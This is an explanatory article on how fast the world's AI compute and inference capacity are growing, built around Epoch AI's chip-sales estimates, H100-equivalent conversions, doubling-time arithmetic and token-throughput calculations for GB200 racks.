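# How fast the world's AI inference compute is growing, and whether the growth can last

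## Inference compute, chip counts and doubling times

AI compute is the total processing power of chips built for artificial intelligence. It limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated that the world's AI compute had been doubling about every seven months since 2022. In October 2026 it found that newly sold capacity had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

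The spending behind this growth is no longer small relative to the US economy. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent the equivalent of 2.3% of US GDP on capital expenditures in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Compute that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years. If spending rose at the same rate, those five companies' capital expenditures would reach roughly a quarter of US GDP by then. Spending doesn't have to rise quite that fast, because each dollar buys a better chip than it did the year before. Even so, the required increase is large enough to make it uncertain whether the growth can continue, and for how long.

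The doubling time depends on the quantity measured. People use "AI compute" to mean either all the chips in existence or the chips sold in a given quarter, and they often mistake a figure for all AI chips for one that covers only the chips used for inference.

### Training and inference

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this for weeks or months. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce output, with the parameters now fixed. A language model writes its answer one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model.

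A developer pays for a training run once per model, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model, so its total cost grows with the number of users and the amount of work each one requests. An agent working on a software project for an afternoon uses far more tokens than a model answering a trivia question.

Training and inference partly overlap. In reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good answers, the model first has to generate many trial answers. Accountants would count this computation as training, but the chips do the same work as when they generate answers for paying customers.

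### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Most of these operations do not depend on one another's results, so a processor can do thousands of them at once. An AI chip is a processor specialised for this parallel arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell families, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Engineers rate these chips by operations per second, counting each multiplication or addition as one operation.

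The rating means little without the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, so a chip's rating at 8 bits is about twice its rating at 16. Developers have found that AI models still work well with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI notes that the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

To add up chips of different makes and ages, Epoch converts them all into one unit, the *H100-equivalent* (H100e). The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak and was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is:

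H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the growth estimates, would count one million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), because a TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit performance because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major labs also use them for training. Another bit width would usually give similar ratios between chips.

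The weights vary a great deal. Dividing the H100e figures by the unit counts in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table gives these:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (a downgraded chip for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |

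The number of chips and their total compute can therefore grow at quite different rates. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs shipped by Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom rose by about 65%, while their total compute doubled because the chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The two measures are easy to confuse because by the end of 2025 the large chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with a total compute of roughly 20 million H100e. These totals match only because the many weak chips happened to balance the strong ones, and they will diverge as newer chips dominate sales.

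The H100e is based on specification sheets, and real performance can fall well short of the peak. The measure can also miss upgrades that help inference considerably. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with the H100's 80. HBM is fast memory mounted beside the processor. The chip has to fetch a model's parameters from it repeatedly while generating text, so memory often limits how quickly the text comes out.

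### Stock and new capacity

The *stock* is all the AI compute sold up to a given date. *New capacity* is the compute sold in one quarter or year, which adds to the stock. The two can grow at different rates.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, three times the level a year earlier, and finds that buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. The stock was therefore about 6.7 million H100e at the start of 2025, and buyers added about 13.3 million during the year. If new capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers would add about 33 million H100e and the stock would reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its previous size. If sales then stopped growing and buyers added another 33 million in 2027, the stock would still grow by more than 60% that year.

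That last case matters for the argument about limits because an end to growth in chip sales is much milder than an end to growth in AI compute. With flat spending, the stock can keep rising for years, though no longer exponentially.

When new capacity grows at a steady rate for long enough, the two growth rates meet. If buyers add an amount *a* in the first year and *g* times more each year after that, the stock after *n* years is:

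*a* × (*g*ⁿ − 1) / (*g* − 1)

As *n* grows, the ratio of one year's stock to the previous year's approaches *g*. With *g* = 2.5, it comes within about 5% of *g* by the fourth year, so people can often treat the two growth rates as the same. For example, Epoch AI's summary of its January estimate refers to "total available computing capacity", but Epoch AI fitted the trend line to the compute sold each quarter. The seven-month doubling time therefore strictly describes new capacity.

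The stock also exceeds the compute running on a given day, because chips take weeks or months to install after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if the delay averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two. Even a short delay leaves a large share of the stock uninstalled because sales are growing so quickly.

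### Doubling time

The *doubling time* of a quantity is how long it takes to double while growing at a constant rate. Let *g* be the yearly growth factor, so that *g* = 3.3 means that a quantity ends the year at 3.3 times its starting size. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of *g* raised to the power *t*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

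The top of the fraction, 12 × ln 2, is always about 8.32. Epoch's January estimate has *g* = 3.3, so ln *g* is 1.194 and the doubling time is 7.0 months. The October estimate has *g* = 2.5, so ln *g* is 0.916 and the doubling time is 9.1 months.

A third value, *g* = 1.45, is a useful floor. It describes growth in new capacity if companies spend the same amount on chips every year and each dollar buys 45% more computing than the year before. Here ln *g* is 0.372 and the doubling time is 22.4 months. This floor may be too high, since Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, which would make the doubling time 32 months.

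| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 7 months | about 390-fold |
| 2.5 | 9 months | about 98-fold |
| 1.45 | 22 months | about 6-fold |

Inference compute that doubles every seven months will, after five years, be about four times as large as it would be if it doubled every nine months. Small revisions to a doubling time, and the uncertainty around it, therefore deserve more attention than they tend to get. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the January estimate ran from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold growth a year, which corresponds to doubling times of about eight months and about six months.

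The doubling time also depends on the period chosen. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, a doubling time of under five months, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for H100s. An average that starts in 2024 rather than 2022 leaves out that rush. Either average describes past growth, and a doubling time calculated from it is a forecast only if we assume the rate will hold.

Discussions of AI also cite another seven-month doubling time, which is unrelated to chips. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The trend has since steepened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, although METR now warns in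 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

### All AI chips, whatever they run

Epoch's seven-month figure covers all AI chips, not just those used for inference. Nobody has a separate count of inference chips, because the same chip can train a model one week and serve it to customers the next. Google's AI lab uses TPUs for both, as Epoch AI notes, and Google also rents them to outside companies, which use them as they like. Epoch's sales table even combines Amazon's Inferentia chips, which are named for inference, with first-generation Trainium chips in a single row.

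Plenty of this computing has no connection to chatbots either. Meta uses a large part of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements appear in a user's feed. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that the split between recommenders and frontier AI was roughly even in mid-2025. Running a recommender is also inference in the strict sense, though it produces a ranking of posts.

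Estimating the growth of inference compute therefore means starting from the growth of all AI compute and correcting it. One correction is for the share of chips that do inference, which can change from year to year. For example, if that share rose from a hypothetical 40% to 50% in a year when total operating compute grew 2.5-fold, inference compute would grow about 3.1-fold. Because the share can't exceed 100%, inference compute can't grow faster than the total indefinitely.

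The other correction is for how well the chips suit the work, and recently it has been the larger of the two in this comparison. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch analysis from November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. It describes what the hardware could do if all of it ran agents, so it does not show how much of it actually did.

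## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but has only occasionally given unit totals, and Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI infers the numbers from the available evidence, which is much stronger for some companies than for others.

An error in the count doesn't necessarily affect the growth rate. If the estimates missed 20% of the chips in every quarter, the true stock would be 25% larger than estimated, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors distort the trend when their percentage size changes over time, as it could with an undercount of only the newest chips.

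Nvidia supplies most of the compute, so the accuracy of Epoch AI's world total depends mainly on how well it counts Nvidia's chips. The compute figures below are sums of the rows for the third quarter of 2025 in Epoch's January 2026 sales table.

| Designer | Main evidence for sales | Thousand H100e sold, Q3 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | 2,373 | 61% |
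| Google | Broadcom's revenue and modelled prices | 796 | 20% |
| Amazon | Data center sizes, later a company disclosure | 388 | 10% |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue and estimated prices | 203 | 5% |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' estimates | 132 | 3% |

### Nvidia and AMD: dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue, mostly from AI chips and the servers around them, separately from its networking revenue. Compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the sales mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

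For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch's price range for the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, is $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, that revenue equals about 300,000 chips, and the full price range gives about 260,000 to 330,000. Roughly two-thirds of Nvidia's fiscal quarter fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips count toward the fourth quarter of 2024. At 2.5 H100e each, they add about 500,000 H100e.

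Price is the weakest input. Reported prices for an H100 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because large buyers get discounts and partly because some reports describe a whole server. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sold for 38% more than the chips inside it. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, and Nvidia doesn't receive the extra money from those sales. Epoch AI uses price ranges wide enough to allow for server sales rather than modeling them in detail.

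Estimating AMD's share takes an extra step because the company reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary server processors as a single figure. AMD has disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from the main Instinct line first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch interpolates the other quarters of 2024 from those two facts. It has less information for 2025, and its estimate of Instinct's share of AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter ranges from 25% to 40%. Even a large error here would barely change the world total.

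### Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers

Google designs its TPUs and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders. To estimate Google's spending, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024 and takes the 65–70% that came from custom processors. It then subtracts Meta's spending of about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

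To turn that into a number of chips, Epoch estimates each TPU's price from the cost of its processor, its memory, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining parts. It assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would therefore sell for $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500, and Epoch's median estimate is about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue. Epoch's split between TPU versions is also uncertain because it relies heavily on conversations with analysts and other experts.

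Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was much too high. In early January 2026 it published a figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on the size of two data center campuses Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. A month later Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch adopted that number. The correction removes about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But as of February 2026 the count understated Amazon's total by leaving out Trainium3, which Amazon had only just launched.

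For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates to reach about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the stronger 910C in 2025, together equivalent to 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascend chips, but Epoch suspects that this covers only chips made entirely within China.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer that Epoch added later, publishes its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,000 small embedded chips, a number it infers from the revenue they brought in, and counts the remaining 110,000 at 0.26 H100e each. That comes to about 29,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the compute sold worldwide that year.

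### A check against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the usual count is 3 million Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips for the same period, about 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% fewer. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, Huang's totals come to about 11.5 million H100e and Epoch's to about 10.7 million, a gap of 7%. Epoch raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure, so the agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence for the model than an independent match would be.

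The pattern of the errors matters more than their size, because a model that overcounts the older generation and undercounts the newer one will understate growth. Epoch says another possible explanation is that some of the missing Blackwell chips are B100s, a cheaper and weaker version. In that case, the shortfall in compute and the effect on the trend would be smaller.

Epoch also publishes a 90% interval for most of its estimates. For several vendors, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input from its plausible range and calculates the number of chips. The interval contains the middle 90% of the results. According to Epoch, most of the intervals span about a factor of two, or roughly 1.5-fold in either direction from the median.

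The intervals for Nvidia are narrower than that, and Huang's disclosure suggests that they are too narrow. The top ends of the intervals for all the Blackwell rows in Epoch AI's table add up to 2.97 million chips through October 2025, slightly below the 3 million that Huang disclosed. Amazon's 1.4 million is also near the bottom of the 1.3 to 2.7 million range from Epoch's data center model.

### Three estimates of growth

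Epoch has published three headline growth rates, each for a different quantity or period.

| Published | What Epoch measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales, all major designers | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales, all major designers | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

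The table's first row describes a stock and the other two describe sales, so the step from 10 months to seven isn't evidence that growth sped up. The first series also seems to have allowed for retired chips, since the total computing power of Nvidia's old Volta chips in Epoch AI's table fell by about a quarter between 2021 and late 2023.

For its January estimate, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly H100e sales since the start of 2022. The line's slope gave a single growth rate for the whole period, 3.3-fold a year. Epoch revised the sales table on the same page later that month. The same kind of fit to the table's 15 quarters from the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 gives about 3.9-fold growth a year. Including the unfinished fourth quarter of 2025 lowers that to 3.4-fold, which may explain part of the difference from the published rate.

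Some of the growth in that table appears because Epoch's figures for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022, while those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024. Epoch considers the effect minimal because these three accounted for less than 10% of production by early 2024. That is true of cumulative production, but the trend line uses quarterly sales, and the three companies supplied about 25% of the compute in the table in the first quarter of 2024. The compute sold by Nvidia and Google alone grew about 3.5-fold a year. This is within Epoch's interval of 2.7 to 4.1, so the seven-month figure still holds as an average for those years.

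Epoch AI's October estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, starts in 2024. It therefore leaves out the rush to buy H100s, when quarterly sales in the January table rose from 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 at the end of 2023.

About two-thirds of the increase in doubling time from seven months to nine comes from leaving out the years before 2024. A line fitted to the January table from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 rises 2.7-fold a year, so the later starting date alone lengthens the doubling time from 7.0 to 8.3 months. The remaining 0.8 months comes from sales since then and from revisions to the estimates. If the comparison uses the 3.9-fold fit instead of the seven-month figure, the later starting date explains about three-quarters of the change.

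There is less evidence that growth has kept slowing since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of it, but they are not statistically significant, so ordinary quarterly variation could plausibly explain them. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

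The January table includes one earlier lull like this. Sales barely rose between the second and third quarters of 2022, from 71,000 to 74,000 H100e, just before the H100 arrived in volume and the surge of 2023 began. One precedent is weak evidence, though, and Rubin may not set off a similar surge.

Individual vendors' sales are even less steady. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was twice the compute of the previous quarter, a rate that would mean 16-fold growth if it continued for a year. Compute grew about 2.5-fold from the third quarter of 2025, which is much closer to the world trend. The number of chips hardly changed over that year, since the January table lists about 780,000 TPUs, totaling 0.8 million H100e, for the earlier quarter.

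### How the stock follows new capacity

The October trend describes sales, but what people can run depends on the stock. The stock's growth over a year is:

stock growth factor = 1 + (compute sold during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

The compute sold in 2025 was twice the stock at the start of the year, so the stock tripled. The rows from 2026 onwards are based on the assumption that sales grow 2.5-fold every year.

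| Year | Sold (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimated) | 13 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 137 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 (projected) | 208 | 345 | 2.5-fold |

The stock's growth rate falls in this example even though the growth rate of sales doesn't. The stock was small relative to sales in 2025 because so much of the earlier growth was recent. As larger years of sales add to the stock, the ratio of new sales to existing stock falls towards 1.5, and the stock's growth falls towards 2.5-fold.

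The same delay had the opposite effect during the H100 rush. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, but the stock of Nvidia computing power in Epoch AI's older series grew only 1.7-fold that year, because it still consisted mostly of chips from the A100's generation. It grew 2.7-fold in 2024, after the surge in sales had passed. A change in sales, including a slowdown, can therefore take a year or more to show fully in the stock.

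Li's November analysis, the source of the 4.6-fold rise in agent capacity, can be used to check the first projected row. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), it found that the combined 8-bit compute of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The January table adds up to about 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, so 2.6-fold growth would have brought the stock to about 33 million by mid-2026. In the example, the stock rises from 20 to 53 million over 2026, and at a constant growth rate it would also reach about 33 million by the middle of the year.

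Press reports sometimes apply the nine-month doubling time to the number of chips. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips, and that the number was doubling roughly every nine months and on pace to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch's doubling time is for computing power, and the number of chips should grow more slowly.

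### What the count leaves out

The count covers dedicated AI chips from six designers. It omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi, chips from start-ups such as Cerebras, and gaming GPUs. Epoch AI thinks the untracked AI chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, but says its research on most of these companies is limited. If companies outside the count expanded faster than those inside it, the measured growth rate would be too low.

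Epoch's separate dataset of GPU clusters, the subject of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10–20% of the world total because it lists individual installations, and researchers can identify only some of them. A count based on revenue includes chips wherever they end up. Some reports mistakenly apply the far lower coverage range to the seven-month figure, as Tech Jack Solutions did in the headline of a brief. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also gives a seven-month doubling time, but for the record computing capacity of a single data center, not the world total.

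The count also doesn't subtract retired chips, though this has hardly mattered so far. If every chip sold before 2024 had gone out of service by the end of 2025, the stock would have been about 1.6 million H100e, or 8%, smaller. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows. Chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the stock when sales grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year. At 1.45-fold a year, which flat spending and better chips might produce, their share is 23%, and ignoring retirements would overstate the stock considerably.

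Another problem is that the count relies on chips' rated computing speed, which doesn't reflect memory and isn't always published. Nvidia's B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, the same as the B200 it replaced, although it has about 100 gigabytes more memory and Epoch AI estimates that it costs about $6,000 more. Huawei's 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rating.

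Finally, the estimate that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 depends on how long chips take to install, and Epoch AI has only limited evidence of that. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut the time to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished machines.

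A constant delay lowers the amount of running compute without changing its growth rate. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a delay of one quarter always leaves about 20% of it idle, and a delay of two quarters leaves 37%. But if a shortage of buildings or electricity stretched the delay from one quarter to two over a year, running compute would only double that year, while the stock of sold chips grew 2.5-fold.

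## From chips to inference: how many tokens the world can serve

Only some of the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were serving users. The best evidence on the split between inference and other work covers a single company.

### How much compute goes to inference

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took the larger share. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e. If the inference share rose from a third to a half over that time, inference compute grew almost sevenfold.

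The even split leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks counting them might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. All of that extra compute is used for inference, so inference would make up about 60% of the compute behind OpenAI's models.

The data on the other large labs are less detailed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives one figure per developer for research, training and inference combined. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, between 38% and 51% of the compute then running. Much of the remainder belongs to cloud businesses, whose customers may train models or run them. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud.

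Amazon said in October 2026 that inference accounts for well over half of AI revenue at AWS, its cloud business. Inference's share of AWS's AI chips may be smaller, because AWS sells some inference by the token, at a price that covers the AI model as well as the hardware. Surveys of corporate buyers give lower numbers. The research firm 451 Research expects inference to rise from 34% of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 to 46% by 2030, according to WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026). Forkast reports that inference makes up 47% of AI "workloads", but workloads are a weak guide to compute because one large training run can use more compute than thousands of small deployments.

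All of this is consistent with inference using between a third and 60% of compute. If it uses half today, moving every remaining chip to inference would double inference compute once, the equivalent of nine months of growth at the recent rate of chip sales. A slower shift would add little in any one year. If the rise from 34% to 46% that 451 Research projects applied to compute, it would increase annual growth in inference compute from 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold.

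### Prefill and decode

Tokens are the usual measure of how much inference a chip performs, but input and output tokens use the chip differently. The input is everything the model has to read, such as the user's question, earlier messages, documents or code. A coding agent may read 25,000 tokens to write 1,000.

In a stage called *prefill*, the chips run all the input tokens through the model together and store some intermediate results for each one to avoid recomputing them later. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "keys and values". The chips use each parameter they load from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so the arithmetic usually takes longer than the loading.

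*Decode* produces the output one token at a time. For each token, the chips load the parameters and the user's KV cache but do little arithmetic with them, so the usual limit is memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chips can read from memory per second.

Serving many users at once makes decode much more efficient, because a single load of the parameters can produce one token for each user in the group, or *batch*. But each user's tokens arrive more slowly as the batch grows. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got 32, and the first token took more than nine seconds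 to arrive for one request in ten.

### What one rack can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses these two stages to estimate how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. The calculation starts with one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. In the basic case, each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

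Chips can load the next set of parameters while they compute with the current one, so Epoch takes the time for each stage to be the larger of two quantities:

time = max(computation time, data-movement time)

At 4 bits each, Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so loading them all takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill loads them once per batch, and decode loads them 1,000 times, once for each output token. Decode also reads each user's KV cache 1,000 times, which adds about half a millisecond per user.

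The computation for prefill comes to 2 operations × 32 billion parameters × 8,000 tokens, or 512 trillion operations per request. The rack can perform 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so this takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, brings it to about 1 millisecond. For a batch of *B* requests, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Computation | Data movement |
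|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens each) | 1.0 × *B* | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* |
| Decode (1,000 tokens each) | 0.5 × *B* | 868 + 0.5 × *B* |
| Both | 1.5 × *B* | 869 + 0.5 × *B* |

The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, so operators can use them to start the next batch's prefill. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of the two totals in the bottom row. The two totals are equal when *B* is about 869. Below that size, adding users raises the rack's output because they share the time spent loading the parameters. Above it, computation is the limit, so adding users slows everyone down without raising output. The maximum output is 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 tokens a second.

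Epoch AI's full calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This helps when memory bandwidth is the limit, and lets the rack approach its maximum with fewer users. The calculation gives about 640,000 tokens a second.

Real systems don't reach their rated speeds, so Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a version that appears to have the same architecture. The runs come from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent, reproducible benchmark of AI chips and serving software. The predictions fit the runs best when the chips were assumed to reach 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. The computing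 correction alone would lower it to 416,000, which makes sense if computation limits a full rack.

The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation. Before calibration, the predictions were five times too high on average, though they were closer for high-throughput runs. The best Kimi runs also used systems much smaller than a 72-chip rack.

### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks by the end of 2025. At roughly 400,000 output tokens a second each, these racks could produce about 20 billion a second in total. The total falls steeply when requests have longer inputs. The last column multiplies the number of requests by the input length per request.

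| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

Between the first row and the second, output falls by 70% while the amount of input text hardly changes. The chips do about as much work as before, but a larger share of it is processing input.

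Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens cuts output 40-fold. A factor of 16 comes from having 16 times as much input to process for every 1,000 tokens written. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the input length. Attention is a modest part of the computation at 8,000 tokens and most of it at 128,000.

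Even 20 billion is close to a ceiling for these chips, because reaching it would require all of them to be installed and used only for inference. If a fifth were not yet installed and half of the rest were used for research and training, the total would be 8 billion.

The estimate also depends on the choice of Kimi as the model. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model when Epoch AI published the estimate, sold for 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many of its tokens.

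On the other hand, the estimate counts only GB200s and GB300s, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Including the other chips would multiply the total by less than 2.5, because many of them are older designs that run large models much less efficiently.

Epoch AI projects growth from trends of 3.4-fold a year in computation and 4.1-fold a year in memory bandwidth. The slower trend eventually limits how fast capacity can grow, and Epoch AI finds that 3.4-fold a year fits both short and long requests well. It extends that rate to 2032, which now looks optimistic because its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in new compute at 2.5-fold a year. Over five years, 3.4-fold annual growth would multiply capacity by about 450, more than four times as much as 2.5-fold growth would.

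### Measuring chips by the agents they can run

The May estimate assumes that the chips process the whole input of every request from the beginning. But a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times during a task, each time with the same long history and a little new text at the end. If the KV cache from the previous call is still available, the chips only need to prefill the new text. SemiAnalysis describes the reuse of earlier text in this kind of work as extremely high.

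*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

This greatly changes the ranking of chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity on the index. The GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, so an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100, although each counts as one H100e.

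Kimi K2.6 illustrates how memory can produce gaps this large. Its KV cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a 262,000-token history fills about 9.2 gigabytes. A group of chips also has to hold the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters before it can store any histories.

| System | Memory (GB) | Left for KV caches (GB) | Histories it can hold | Histories per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 | 140 | 15 | 1.9 |
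| 8 H200s | 1,128 | 628 | 68 | 8.6 |
| 72 GB300s | 20,700 | 20,200 | 2,200 | 31 |

By memory size alone, a GB300 can hold 16 times as many agents' histories as an H100. The model's parameters take up most of the H100 server's memory and almost none of the GB300 rack's.

Bandwidth also matters more for agents because their histories are long. Each read of the parameters serves every user in a batch, but each user has a separate cache. With 8,000-token inputs, the chips spend as long reading caches as parameters once a batch reaches about 1,800 users. With 262,000-token histories, that happens at only about 55 users, so batching helps much less.

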